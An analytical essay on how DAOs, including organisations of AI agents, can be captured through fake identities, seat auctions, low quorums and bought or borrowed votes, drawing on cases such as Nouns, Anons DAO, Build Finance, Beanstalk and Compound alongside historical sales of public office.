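Liad Wagman and Conitzer (2008) soften this result in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* by assuming that each extra vote costs something. If *c* is that cost as a fraction of what a voter gains when their side wins, an extra vote is worth casting only if it raises that side's chance of winning by more than *c*. When both sides have some votes, the voting rule can therefore let the leading side win with probability ½ + *c* × its lead, up to a maximum of 1. If *c* is 1%, a lead of 50 votes makes victory certain. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority gets its way approaches 1.

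This helps with minor decisions but not with control of a large treasury. If a false name costs $1 and victory is worth $100,000 to the attacker, *c* is 0.00001 and certainty requires a lead of 50,000 votes. Voters can also form a group and share the cost of extra names. Wagman and Conitzer found that a rule proof against such groups is fairly unlikely to choose the majority's option, even with many voters.

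### What the remedies cost

Requiring a deposit from each member is the simplest way to make false names expensive. But if the deposit is refundable, an attacker loses only the use of the money. With a $100 deposit and an interest rate of 5%, 1,000 false members cost about $27 for a two-day vote, although the attacker needs $100,000 upfront. Holding deposits for a year raises the cost to $5,000, but honest members' money is tied up for a year too. Giving one vote per $100 deposit is also a form of voting in proportion to money.

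ERC-8004 has a reputation registry, but its reviewers are as easy to copy as its agents. The contract prevents owners from reviewing their own agents, but they can get around this with a new wallet. On BSC, Xiong and colleagues found that 20 reviewers got their first funds from the same source. Those 20 wrote 21,863 reviews, about three-quarters of all reviews on that network.

Across the three networks, between 59% and 91% of reviewers shared a first funder with others. Strangers can receive their first funds from the same exchange, so this doesn't prove fraud, but the largest groups also repeated the same scores and tags. A single review can also distort the contract's average. The most-reviewed agent averaged 99.9 over 1,552 reviews, and one new review of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Better scoring could fix the average, but it wouldn't stop an operator from running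 100 well-behaved agents for a year and then using them together in one vote.

Hardware attestation uses a secure chip to sign a statement about which program is running. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the ways to verify what an agent does. It could show that a voter is running the promised software, but not that this is the only copy. A DAO could allow one vote per chip, but then whoever bought the most chips would have the most votes. Members without the right hardware would lose their votes, and everyone would have to trust the manufacturer.

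*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, even a single chat session, so that others can look up information such as its safety record. Ten copies would have ten IDs. That helps an investigator find the copy that caused harm, but the IDs are a poor basis for deciding who gets a vote unless each one also leads to an owner. Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, a proposed addition to ERC-8004, has a similar limit. A provider verifies the details in an agent's registration file, but an operator with 100 genuine agents could presumably have all 100 verified. Xia and colleagues found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards specifically for AI agents had reached final status.

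Giving each verified human owner one vote deals with copying more directly. On Moltbook, it would have reduced the electorate from 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 owners, or fewer if some people had several accounts. The organisation has to pay for identity checks, and owners lose some privacy. Companies need a separate rule, because an owner who wants a second vote could set up a second company. The agents also become delegates who cast a person's vote, rather than members. That may be acceptable, but it is a much more modest idea than an organisation of AI agents.

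Personhood credentials could protect the owners' privacy. In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) describe a credential that an issuer gives each person only once, after checking a government document or a biometric such as an iris scan. The holder can then prove to a website that they are a person without revealing which one, and websites can't link their visits. A person could use the credential to register one voting agent. If a DAO accepts several issuers, someone may get a credential from each, but this still limits the number of false votes per person.

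People can still sell or rent their credentials. Idena, a blockchain that aims to give each person one account, makes all users solve picture puzzles at the same time, which satisfies Douceur's condition that tests be simultaneous. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that organisers nevertheless controlled groups of accounts by paying real people to pass the test. A proof of personhood shows that a person took part in registration, but not who controls the vote afterwards. Buying accounts is probably easier when agents do the voting, because the seller doesn't have to turn up again until the next test.

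Organisations with both human and AI members could also cap the agents' combined share of the vote. If 1,000 people vote and the cap is 20%, the agents together count for at most 250 votes. This keeps agents from outnumbering people, but one operator can still dominate the agents' share. An operator with 9,000 of 10,000 agents would control 225 of the 250 votes. The cap also gives operators a reason to pass their agents off as people, so it works only if the organisation can tell agents from people. It has no use in a DAO made up entirely of agents.

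Electoral rolls rely on a central authority, which Douceur's network lacked. An official matches a name to an address and removes duplicates. Residence is a useful test because a person can live in only a few places at once. Until 1948, however, British law let some owners of business premises vote in a second constituency. The required period of residence can be short. In *Dunn v. Blumstein* (1972), the US Supreme Court struck down Tennessee's one-year requirement and considered 30 days ample time to check for fraud.

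An agent can run in many places at once, so it has no residence to test. A waiting period is a small burden on the agent's operator, but it gives other members time to check whether agents share funding or behave identically. Equal votes seem to require something like an electoral roll, with a registrar who can verify the people behind the agents. But the registrar could also reject genuine voters, so a faction that wants to control the treasury could start by taking over the register.

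## Seats sold by auction

An organisation that auctions its seats doesn't need a registrar to decide who counts as a member. A contract offers one new seat at fixed intervals, the highest bidder gets it, the payment goes to the treasury, and the seat carries one vote. The best-known example is Nouns DAO, which funds art, charity and odd experiments around a set of pixel-art characters. On August 8, 2021, it began auctioning one character, called a Noun, every 24 hours. The first sold for 613 ETH ($2.1 million) and another a few days later for 36.69 ETH, after which the price settled at about 150 ETH, according to Every's *Will DAOs replace Corporations?* (2021). The treasury held $20 million less than two months after the auctions began.

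Anyone with the money can join such an organisation without asking permission, and the organisation earns an income without charging dues. Fake members also cost as much as real ones. An operator who wants votes for 100 copies of an agent has to win 100 auctions, which takes more than three months at one seat a day, unless existing members sell their seats.

The drawback is that an auction tests only how much a bidder will pay, not whether it will read proposals or wants the organisation to succeed. An AI agent usually bids with its operator's money, so a careless agent with a rich operator will outbid a capable agent with a poor one.

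### Anons DAO

Anons DAO adapted the Nouns design for registered AI agents and launched its contracts in February 2026. The auction contract holds two 12-hour auctions a day, with a reserve price of 0.01 ETH. Each new bid must be at least 5% higher than the last, and the contract refunds the outbid agent.

A bid in the last five minutes extends the auction by another five, so an agent can't win just by bidding in the final second. But two agents instructed to outbid each other could keep the auction going for hours. Raising the price from 0.01 to 1 ETH takes 95 minimum increases, or about eight hours if each agent waits until the last moment. The Anons DAO guide sensibly tells agents to set a maximum bid.

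When a seat sells, 95% of the price goes to the treasury and 5% to the DAO's creator, Clawdia. If nobody bids, the creator gets the seat for free, as Anons DAO also explains in its summary for human readers. This is a poor incentive, because a sale at the reserve price of 0.01 ETH earns the creator 0.0005 ETH, while a failed auction gives it a seat that would cost anyone else at least 20 times that amount.

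QuickNode's *Clawdia* shows a registry entry whose stated purpose is to develop a group of projects, including Anons DAO, and to raise the value of the $CLAWDIA token. If this Clawdia is the creator and not a namesake, it receives every unsold seat and also has a declared duty to a different set of investors, the holders of $CLAWDIA.

Anons DAO's documents don't give the number of holders or proposals. The auction schedule allows at most about 480 seats between the launch on February 8 and early October 2026. The actual number could be much lower, because a new auction starts only after someone settles the previous one. The treasury's balance is also uncertain. The guide gives 0.328 WETH (a token worth the same as ether) in a sample reply to a treasury query, but this isn't a verified balance, and the guide lists two different treasury addresses.

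Even so, the sample figure shows how cheap a capture could be. Suppose an agent wins one seat for 0.01 ETH and proposes sending the whole treasury to itself. Its own vote meets the quorum. If nobody votes against the proposal, the agent can collect 0.328 WETH, about 33 times the price of the seat. The 12-hour auction, 48-hour vote and 24-hour timelock take three and a half days in total. The attack needs about seven transactions, which the guide estimates at 0.001 ETH each. Including these, the agent would still collect about 19 times what it spent.

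A single vote against would stop this attack, because a tie fails. But seats bought after the snapshot can't vote on the proposal, so the four auctions that could end during the 48 hours of voting wouldn't help the defence. The defender also has to notice the proposal. Anons DAO can send a message to an agent's server when a new proposal appears, but the attempt times out after five seconds and Anons DAO doesn't retry. The guide recommends checking for new events every ten minutes as a backup.

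An attacker facing more defenders can buy more seats and, if the attack succeeds, recover most of the money. If 34 other seats all vote against, the attacker needs 35, which would take 17 or 18 days to buy at two a day and cost 0.35 ETH at the reserve price. Of this, 0.3325 ETH goes into the treasury, which the attacker then empties. The attacker loses only the creator's 5%, or 0.0175 ETH. Rival bids would raise the price, but a successful attacker would still recover 95% of it. Honest bidders, who only want a vote, don't get this money back, so an attacker confident of success can afford to outbid them.

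The creator can gain seats without bidding. If nobody bid for thirty days and someone settled each auction promptly, it would receive 60 seats. An outsider would then need 61 seats to outvote the creator, which means winning every auction for a month and spending at least 0.61 ETH. The guide suggests that members can decide later what to do with the unsold seats, but by then the creator may have most of the votes.

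A percentage quorum may not protect a young DAO. Code4rena's *Nouns Builder contest* (2022), an audit of software for DAOs modelled on Nouns, found that the quorum had no effect when there were few seats. Contracts calculate in whole numbers, so 10% of nine seats can round down to zero.

Other members' silence is a realistic assumption. In July 2026, one address used 882 billion tokens to pass a proposal that took more than $21 million from the treasury of the cryptocurrency BONK. The buyer had acquired about $8 million worth of tokens, partly by borrowing. The proposal openly included an instruction to send the money and stayed up for a week, but only six others voted, according to Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M*.

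### Why a cheap seat can be worth buying

A DAO's book value per seat is its treasury divided by the number of seats. If a seat trades for less than that, a buyer who gets the treasury paid out makes a profit without improving anything. This can happen when a DAO has more money than good uses for it. One early complaint on the Nouns DAO forum was that the treasury was "growing faster than ideas to deploy it".

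Uneven auction prices create the same opportunity. At one point early buyers had paid an average of 131.32 ETH, while the cheapest seat had cost 36.69 ETH. If every holder could have withdrawn an equal share of the proceeds, the owner of that seat would have gained almost 95 ETH. Dialectic Group's *A Nouns Governance Attack* counted 23 buyers who had paid less than the average.

By 2023, traders were buying Nouns below book value to profit from the difference. Blockworks' *Nouns DAO is forking again* reported a market price as low as 25 ETH against a book value of about 27 ETH. Traders could collect the profit through a mechanism that let dissenting members split off with their share of the treasury, and by July 2024 the treasury had fallen to 40% of its $50 million peak, according to *Heal Noun O'Clock* (2024).

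Book value also attracts investors to DAOs that sell ordinary tokens. In May 2026, an investor proposed that Gnosis DAO, which funds software for Ethereum, let token holders swap their tokens for a share of its treasury of over $220 million. Each token traded at $131, while its share of the treasury was worth about $170, according to Protos' *'RFV Raiders' target Gnosis DAO for treasury redemption proposal*. Supporters thought holders deserved the assets their tokens represented, while opponents replied that the DAO had never promised them the treasury. Members rejected the proposal but later approved a simpler version that the investor's side had developed with the founders, according to Protos' *DeFi drama*.

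### How buyers captured Nouns DAO

By April 2026, a small group of anonymous holders had enough Nouns to pass proposals alone. *Nouns Is Dead, Long Live Nouns* (Peaster, 2026) describes how they had first kept other members from passing anything by withholding their own votes for months.

A group with enough seats can block a proposal by not voting, because a proposal needs a minimum number of votes in favour. Suppose the quorum is 150 votes, the group has 160 seats, and all the other active members have 140. The others can't reach the quorum even if they all agree. The group can reach it alone, and if the others vote against, it still wins by 160 to 140. Blocking a proposal by not voting leaves no votes against on the record, so an outsider could easily mistake it for apathy.

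The voting record fits this account but doesn't prove it. In Juan Gramajo's Hugging Face dataset of 983 Nouns proposals, 55.9% of the first 785 passed, compared with 28.4% of those from early 2025 to July 2026. Gramajo attributes the fall to the DAO becoming more conservative, but weaker proposals or members losing interest would also lower the rate.

In April the group passed Proposal 955, which raised the reserve price to 2.8 ETH, the book value of a Noun. Only ten voters took part. The proposer cited "voter dilution and near-zero voter retention" and argued that most bidders were "scalpers" who wanted to resell their Nouns and had never voted. Peaster points out that the proposer's account had never voted either.

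The complaint about dilution has some substance, because selling a new seat for less than book value lowers the book value of every existing seat. Later figures from gami, a longtime member, put the treasury at about 4,000 ETH and imply a market price of about 1.15 ETH per Noun. At a book value of 2.8 ETH per Noun, that treasury corresponds to roughly 1,430 seats. Selling another 365 in a year at 1.15 ETH would add about 420 ETH but reduce the book value by 12%, to 2.46 ETH. A holder who regards a Noun as an investment has good reason to stop such sales.

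Holders' failure to vote is a weaker reason to close the auctions. Nouncil, a club within Nouns that votes as a group, deals with this by removing members whose participation falls below 69%. A high price keeps out scalpers, but also artists and other people who might have voted. It also doesn't make existing holders vote, and some of them had chosen not to.

Peaster predicted that the change would cut off the DAO's main income and keep out anyone who might outvote the group. Of the 102 auctions held between the change and mid-August, 101 ended without a bid, according to *Fake World Assets* (gami, 2026). Few people would pay 2.8 ETH for something they could buy from a member for less than half as much. The contract destroyed 26 of the unsold Nouns and sent the other 75 to the treasury.

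Members tried to reopen entry. Tally's *Resume the Proliferation* (2026), a proposal posted on May 16 on a site for DAO votes, would have returned the reserve price to zero. Members tried again two weeks later with Tally's *Make Nouns Bid Again!* (2026). Neither proposal reached the quorum.

In August, gami proposed putting 24 of the treasury's Nouns in an online prize draw. Each winner could keep the Noun or take its market value in cash, so some winners might become new voters. A day before voting closed, the proposal was losing 309 votes to 114. A month earlier, Tally's *Nudge × Nouns* (2026), a partnership that cost the treasury 0.0001 ETH, had passed 330 to 6. The same group may have cast most of the votes against the draw and most of the votes for the partnership, but the totals alone are not enough to confirm this.

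Peaster also worried that the new majority might loot the treasury. Judging by gami's figures, that hadn't happened by August. Most of the 4,000 ETH was earning interest, and the DAO also held 484,743 USDC, according to Tally's *Nouns Treasury Management* (2026). So far the evidence shows that the group took lasting control by closing the membership, which is a form of capture, but it doesn't show theft.

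The treasury's unsold seats could still change the balance of power, because by August it held about 600 Nouns, almost twice the 330 votes that passed the partnership. In July, Tally's *Delegate Treasury Nouns to Nouncil.eth* (2026) proposed lending the treasury's votes to Nouncil, a club whose 31 active members have one vote each within it. Nouncil controlled only 37 votes at the time, so the loan would have made it by far the largest voter. But the group behind Proposal 955 could use the same method to lend those votes to itself.

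Raising the reserve price would do more damage in Anons DAO, because unsold seats there go to the creator. If the reserve rose beyond what any agent would pay, the creator would receive two seats a day for as long as the auctions continued. The Anons guide doesn't make clear who could raise it. Its sample proposals include changing the reserve price, with the caveat "if governance controls it".

### When governments sold offices

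Governments sold positions of power long before DAOs did, usually to pay for wars. In 1646, during a war with the Ottoman Empire over Crete, Venice began selling noble status, which came with seats on its Great Council. The price was 100,000 ducats per family, 60,000 as a gift and 40,000 as a loan. Over 100 families had bought noble status by 1718. The existing nobles voted on each applicant, and the older families kept most of the highest posts.

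A Venetian payment covered every adult man in the family and his descendants, so a family with five sons got more votes for its money than a family with one. Anons and Nouns avoid this problem by charging for each vote, but nobody in either can turn away a bidder who obviously plans to empty the treasury.

In France, the crown sold tens of thousands of judicial and financial posts. From 1604, an owner could leave a post to an heir by paying an annual fee of one-sixtieth of its official value. The posts became property, so the crown couldn't take them back without paying for them. Judges who owned their seats obstructed royal reforms for much of the eighteenth century. When the revolutionaries abolished the sale of offices in 1789, they promised the owners compensation. Nouns members similarly can't remove the group's seats without taking property that it bought under the rules.

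Montesquieu nevertheless defended the practice in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He expected that if a monarchy didn't sell posts openly, poor and greedy courtiers would sell them in secret. This is also the best argument for auctioning seats in an agent organisation. Selling seats at a public price may be better than having a registrar who takes bribes, especially if the registrar is an AI agent that clever wording can fool.

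The sale of Spanish governorships in Peru gives the clearest evidence about who buys power. Jenny Guardado's *Office-Selling, Corruption, and Long-Term Development in Peru* (2018) uses the prices the crown charged for provincial posts in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Governors could make money by forcing Indigenous communities to buy goods at inflated prices, and some provinces offered much more opportunity for this than others. When European wars left the crown short of money, it cared less about a candidate's other qualities. The timing of the wars had little to do with conditions in any one province, which helps separate the effect of selling posts from that of local differences.

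Guardado found that governorships of provinces with more to extract sold for higher prices and attracted worse buyers. Today, households in the provinces where governorships sold for high prices consume less and have less schooling and fewer public services. The link to the present is less certain than the finding about prices, because a province that was easy to exploit might have ended up poorer under any governor. Guardado argues that bad governors probably contributed by increasing conflict and damaging trust.

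When a DAO auctions a seat, the auction can also favor a bidder who plans to abuse it. Suppose an honest agent thinks a vote in Anons DAO is worth 0.02 ETH. Another agent sees a 50% chance of taking the sample treasury of 0.328 WETH, so it can bid up to about 0.16 ETH and still expect to break even. It outbids the honest agent, and would bid more if the treasury were larger. The comparison with Spanish governors is limited, because the people they exploited never agreed to the arrangement, while DAO members paid to join and risk mainly what they put in.

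### Would other rules help?

Anons DAO could remove its most unusual weakness by destroying unsold seats instead of giving them to the creator. It would still have a one-vote quorum, and buyers could still accumulate seats.

Seats that expire would force a group to keep paying for its power. If Nouns expired after a year, the group that closed the auctions in April 2026 would have to reopen them or lose its own votes by about April 2027. But the newest seats expire last, so a group could buy every seat sold in one month, close the auctions, and hold the only remaining votes after another 11 months. Expiry therefore needs a second rule that prevents members from closing the auctions. Short terms also give owners less reason to care about the future. Spanish governors in Peru typically served about five years, and this didn't restrain them because they had to recover the price of the post before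 they left.

Another repair is to tax seats at a price that each owner declares. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed such a tax for property in general in *Radical Markets* (2018). The owner pays a percentage of the declared price every year and must sell to anyone who offers that price, so nobody could close the membership. With a 10% tax, a group that declared 2.8 ETH for each of 300 Nouns would pay 84 ETH a year to keep them. If it declared less to save tax, its opponents could buy the seats for less.

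France tried something similar in 1771, when it made most office-holders declare the value of their own posts and pay an annual tax of 1% of that value. Many declared low values to reduce the tax, and regretted it when the revolutionary government used those figures to calculate their compensation.

The tax would make control of a DAO harder to keep but easier to seize, since an attacker could buy a majority before other members had time to react. Anyone with half the seats can control the whole treasury, so an attack is profitable if half the seats cost less than the treasury is worth. To prevent this, owners would have to declare a price of at least twice the book value, or 5.6 ETH for a Noun. A 10% tax on that is 0.56 ETH a year, almost half the market price of the seat. Few honest members would pay that much to keep their vote.

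*Votes as buy orders* proposes making voters financially liable for what they support. Anyone who votes with their tokens would also have to offer to buy the same number of tokens at 80% of the price at the start of the vote. If 160 seats worth 1 ETH each pass a harmful proposal, other members can sell the voters 160 more seats for 128 ETH. But the liability depends on the number of votes cast, not the size of the treasury, so an agent that passes a proposal alone with one seat worth 0.01 ETH would have to offer only 0.008 ETH.

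Nouns members have also considered secret ballots and auctions with sealed bids, in a proposal on Tally. Sealed bids would keep bidders from reacting to each other's bids, and a secret ballot would make votes harder to buy because the buyer couldn't check how the seller voted. Neither would have stopped a group from withholding its votes.

In *Economic DAO Governance* (2024), Stanford law professor Jeff Strnad proposes a series of auctions in which the winner gets temporary control of a DAO and anyone can try to win it away later. He calls this contestable control. It is meant to give power to whoever has the most promising business plan, while sharing enough of the gains with other parties that they still want to invest. The idea is at an early stage. Stanford Law School scheduled three talks on it for a conference in May 2026, including one on live experiments.

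In principle, competition for control could make capturing a cash treasury pointless. If two bidders each plan to take 4,000 ETH from Nouns, each should be willing to pay almost 4,000 ETH for control. If that money went to the existing holders, they would get back nearly everything the winner took. In Anons DAO, by contrast, the attacker can get the same power for 0.01 ETH.

This protection depends on at least two well-funded, independent bidders. AI agents could help, because software can watch every auction and bid whenever control is selling for less than the treasury is worth. But two agents with the same operator have no reason to bid against each other, and nothing in the auction distinguishes them from real rivals. The design also suits a business better than a group like Nouns, because someone who wants to spend 4,000 ETH on charity gets no money back and would lose the auction to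 someone who planned to keep the ETH.

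## Voting thresholds, quorums and the cost of a majority

A buyer who wants a DAO's treasury needs enough votes to pass one proposal. The voting rules set that number, and in some large DAOs they are not much safer than Anons DAO's quorum of one vote.

### What each setting does

The proposal threshold is the number of votes a member needs to submit a proposal. It limits spam. If proposers have to keep those votes until the proposal takes effect, they also share in any damage it does. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined the rules of 48 large DAOs. Nineteen relied only on a proposal threshold, while 13 let only certain trusted accounts submit proposals.

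The voting delay is the time between submitting a proposal and the snapshot. Members can use it to activate their votes or buy more. An attacker can do both before submitting, so a short delay mainly hurts the defenders. ENS DAO opened voting after one block, about 12 seconds. In *Adding ProposalBond to ENS Governor to make proposing more accessible*, a proposal to change this, steward.estmcmxci.eth conceded that the setting "leaves the DAO open to attack" and reported support for a 24-hour delay.

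The voting period gives members time to notice a bad proposal, but it also delays good ones. When the period ends, the contract checks whether the vote met the quorum and the approval threshold. Lido and Frax, two financial DAOs, let some proposals pass unless enough members vote against them. Only trusted parties can start these votes, because an attacker could otherwise wear members out by making them reject one harmful proposal after another.

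### How large should a majority be?

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the choice of a voting threshold as a trade-off between two costs. One is the harm a decision does to the members who lose the vote. In a DAO with 600 seats and a simple majority, the holders of 301 seats can divide the treasury among themselves and leave the holders of the other 299 with nothing. A higher threshold limits how many members can be outvoted, and under unanimity nobody loses anything against their will.

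The other cost is reaching agreement. It grows with the threshold because there are more members to persuade, and it grows fastest near unanimity because every member can then demand something in return for a yes vote. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs.

On this account, 50% is not a special threshold. A low threshold is fine for a vote on a new logo, which does the losers little harm, but a vote that could empty the treasury deserves a high one. Debian's 3:1 rule for its founding documents follows the same logic. AI agents could make higher thresholds more practical because they can negotiate with hundreds of others in minutes, though a member could still hold out for payment.

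Buchanan and Tullock assumed that people choose a voting rule before they know which side of future votes they will be on. In a DAO, anyone can buy voting power later, and an attacker who does so already knows how they will vote. The expected harm from a low threshold therefore depends on how much it costs to buy a majority.

### The price of a raid

Suppose a DAO has *N* seats and an attacker holds *a* of them. A share *t* of the other members turn out, and they all vote against the attacker's proposal. It passes if the attacker's share of the votes cast is larger than the approval threshold *m*:

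*a* / (*a* + *t*(*N* − *a*)) > *m*

Solving for *a* gives the number of seats the attacker needs:

*a* > *mtN* / (1 − *m* + *mt*)

If an attacker votes all its seats in a 600-seat body and 20% of the other seats vote, it needs more than 0.5 × 0.2 × 600 / 0.6 = 100 seats for a simple majority, so at least 101. A two-thirds threshold raises this to 172.

The treasury is worth 600 times the book value of a seat. If the attacker takes all of it and the seats then become worthless, buying 101 seats is profitable at any price per seat below about 5.9 times book value (600/101). The table gives the same calculation for other levels of turnout.

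| Turnout among other members | Seats needed, simple majority | Break-even price (× book value) | Seats needed, two-thirds | Break-even price (× book value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29 | 20.7 | 55 | 10.9 |
| 20% | 101 | 5.9 | 172 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 201 | 3.0 | 301 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 301 | 2.0 | 401 | 1.5 |

Turnout matters more than the threshold here. Raising turnout from 20% to 100% triples the number of seats the attacker needs, while raising the threshold from a simple majority to two-thirds adds 70%. If seats trade below book value, as they did in Nouns, no threshold can make a raid unprofitable, because even buying every seat would cost less than the treasury is worth.

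The first row of the table is more typical than it looks. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), found that holders used an average of only 5% of all tokens in recent votes at 26 DAOs. This figure understates turnout somewhat if some of the tokens are held in treasuries and cannot be used to vote.

The calculation assumes that the price stays the same while the attacker buys 101 of the 600 seats, which is unlikely. The survey found enough tokens on sale at two large exchanges to match the average vote in only two of the 26 DAOs. However, it left out exchanges run by companies, where an attacker can buy many more. The price also matters less when the treasury is very large. Ampleforth, a currency project, had a treasury worth about five times as much as all the votes that members had activated. That figure excludes Ampleforth's own tokens, whose price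 would probably crash after a raid.

A quorum helps when very few members vote. Suppose the 600-seat DAO decides by simple majority and requires at least 60 votes in favour. At 20% turnout, the quorum makes no difference because an attacker already needs 101 seats to win. At 5% turnout, it raises the number of seats needed from 29 to 60. In general, a 10% quorum makes an attack harder only if fewer than about one in nine of the other members vote against the attacker.

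A higher quorum would protect the DAO at higher levels of turnout, but it would also stop honest proposals. If 120 members usually vote and the quorum is 102 votes in favour, a proposal needs the support of 85% of them.

It also matters which votes count toward the quorum. Suppose a DAO requires 150 votes of any kind and an attacker controls 101 seats. The attacker's proposal fails if nobody else votes, but if 99 members vote against it, their votes complete the quorum and it passes 101 to 99. ENS DAO avoids this problem by counting only Yes and Abstain votes. Its quorum is 1% of all tokens, though, so the DAO relies on opponents voting to stop a bad proposal. ENS DAO's *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)* (2026) met the quorum with 1.14 million votes in favour, but failed because 3.86 million were cast against it. About 5% of all tokens were used in the vote.

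### Build Finance: nobody voted

Build Finance was a DAO that funded new cryptocurrency projects. On February 9, 2022, an account called suho.eth proposed giving itself the power to create new tokens. A moderator urged members to vote against the proposal, and it failed. The attacker behind the account moved their tokens to another wallet and tried again. This time the bot that announced proposals in the group's chat missed the proposal, and it passed, according to The Block's *Build Finance DAO suffers 'hostile governance takeover,' loses $470,000* (2022).

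The blog essay *Who Controls a DAO?* reports that the second vote passed by 5,000 to 0, out of 130,000 tokens, in a 24-hour voting period. The attacker won with less than 4% of the tokens because nobody opposed the proposal. A quorum of 10% would have required 13,000 tokens, though the attacker might have been able to buy that many.

The attacker created more than a billion tokens and traded them for the valuable tokens that others had deposited on exchanges. The Block's estimate of $470,000 is roughly the value of the 160 ETH that the attacker moved to a service for hiding transactions. The security firm Beosin (2022) puts the profit at $1.12 million, mainly because it also counts about $500,000 in tokens that track the dollar. Build Finance's code accepted the vote as valid, and CryptoSlate's *Build Finance DAO hostile takeover, treasury drained* points out that whether this was an attack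 is a matter of definition.

*Who Controls a DAO?* suggests counting non-voters as supporters of the status quo, so that a change of management would need more than half of all tokens. Delaware's company law has a similar rule for mergers. The paper's rule would have stopped this raid, but a DAO with 5% turnout could never pass anything if it used the rule for every decision. The rule makes more sense for a short list of drastic changes, such as handing over the right to create tokens.

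### Beanstalk: votes on loan

Beanstalk, which issued a token meant to be worth one dollar, had a much higher threshold. Its emergency rule let a proposal skip the normal process if it had a two-thirds majority and 24 hours had passed, as the security firm Halborn explains. On April 17, 2022, an attacker used the rule to take about $77 million of users' assets, according to Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022).

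The attacker first submitted two proposals, using a donation to Ukraine as cover, and waited a day. Then, in a single transaction, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, bought enough voting power for a two-thirds majority, executed the theft and repaid the lenders. A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower repays it within the same transaction.

A higher threshold would have helped little, because borrowing more votes for a few seconds costs very little. Beanstalk's mistake was counting voting power at the moment of the decision. A snapshot from even one block earlier would have made the flash loan useless, because a flash loan cannot last from one block to the next. The Paypers reported that Beanstalk's project leads admitted they "did not use a flash loan resistant measure". A security firm had audited the contracts, but before Beanstalk introduced the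 flaw.

DAOs have emergency rules because their normal procedures are slow. A vote in ENS DAO takes at least nine days, which nick.eth considers too long when someone is exploiting a bug (*Enable Root and Registrar Security Controllers*). ENS DAO's remedy was emergency controls that can only switch off certain parts of the system. Beanstalk's emergency rule, by contrast, let a majority do anything, including send the money away.

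After the theft, Beanstalk's founders paused the protocol and removed voting. This was probably the right decision, but it means the voters never had the final say.

### Compound: a late majority

The attackers in the Compound case bought most of their votes. In July 2024, a group known as the Golden Boys won a vote on Proposal 289, which would move 499,000 of the lending protocol's tokens, worth about $24 million, into a vault the group controlled. It was the group's third attempt.

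Pahari and colleagues traced the votes to 29 wallets, which had acquired about 560,000 tokens through four exchanges over four months and borrowed another 118,000 from Compound itself. Forum members suspected that the group held only about 325,000. Opposition also fell with each attempt, perhaps because members expected the third to fail like the first two.

Thirty-four minutes before voting closed, the proposal had only about 118,600 votes in favour. The group then cast another 563,591, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000. Opponents cast more than 630,000 votes, which exceeded the average total of about 510,000 for a Compound vote in early 2024. In the capture formula, turnout is a fixed number, but in practice people turn out when they see a threat. By waiting, the group hid the threat until it was too late to respond.

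Several DAOs have rules against this. On the last day of a Lido vote, members can only vote against. Frax, Origin and Angle extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. That rule would have applied to the Compound proposal, which reached its quorum of 400,000 votes in favour only in the final rush. Members would have had two more days to find another 50,000 votes. Pahari and colleagues found no such protection in the other 44 DAOs they studied.

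The Golden Boys cancelled the transfer within days, after negotiating a plan to pay part of the protocol's income to token holders. Compound later gave a trusted party the power to cancel proposals.

### How common each weakness is

Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 attacks and similar incidents on DAOs. Fourteen involved control of large numbers of tokens, nine exploited people's habits or the websites they vote through, nine exploited faulty code, and four involved bribery. These counts overlap because eight incidents combined several methods. Professional auditors look almost entirely at code, so they would miss most of these problems. The researchers found their cases through news reports, papers and conversations with experts, and probably missed many failed attempts on small DAOs.

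Pahari and colleagues reviewed the same 28 cases and concluded that different rules or better governance code would have prevented 16. In ten of those 16, the attacker acquired tokens to win a vote. Five of the ten attacks failed, each time because a trusted party stepped in.

An attacker can sometimes win a vote with tokens they already own, without buying more. In six of the 26 DAOs in the survey, at least one account held more tokens than the total that members had activated for voting. If the account's owner had activated those tokens just before a snapshot, other members might have had no time to respond.

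Indexed Finance, a nearly abandoned investment project, survived two raids in November 2023, partly because votes were counted from a snapshot of earlier token holdings. The first buyer lost narrowly. The members then proposed locking the remaining assets in a contract that nobody could ever open. A day later, a second buyer with more tokens proposed taking control of the assets. This buyer had enough votes to pass its own proposal but couldn't use them against the members' plan, because the snapshot for that plan came before the purchase. The members' plan would also take effect first, so they could credibly threaten to lock the assets away for good. The buyer withdrew in return for about $10,000.

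### When a minority can block everything

A high threshold makes a DAO harder to capture but makes its proposals easier to block. In the 600-seat example with 20% turnout, someone with 100 seats can block any proposal that needs a simple majority, even if all the other voters support it. With a two-thirds threshold, 55 seats are enough, and with a 90% threshold, only 14 are needed. Blocking can also be profitable, since the blocker keeps the seats and can ask for money to stop.

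The Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, is the standard example of a unanimity rule. Under the liberum veto, a single deputy could end a session by objecting, which also cancelled everything the session had passed. A deputy first did this in 1652. Roughly a third of the 150 or so sessions between 1573 and 1763 produced no laws, mostly because of the veto, and during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III only one session produced any. Foreign governments that wanted to keep the country weak needed to bribe only one deputy.

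Polish nobles could get around the liberum veto by forming a confederation, a temporary league whose assemblies decided by majority. The constitution of 1791 abolished the veto, but Russia and Prussia partitioned the country again two years later. Poland's small army and powerful neighbours also contributed to its collapse, though the veto had made it much harder to raise taxes for a larger army.

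Quorums can have a similar effect. Gnars DAO's documentation proposal missed its quorum despite 70% approval, and the group that controls Nouns DAO at first blocked other proposals by withholding its votes. Italian opponents of referendums have long used the same tactic, because a vote to repeal a law counts only if more than half the electorate takes part. In 2005, Catholic bishops urged people to stay at home during a referendum on fertility treatment. Most of those who voted wanted to relax the law, but turnout was only about 26%, so the law remained in force.

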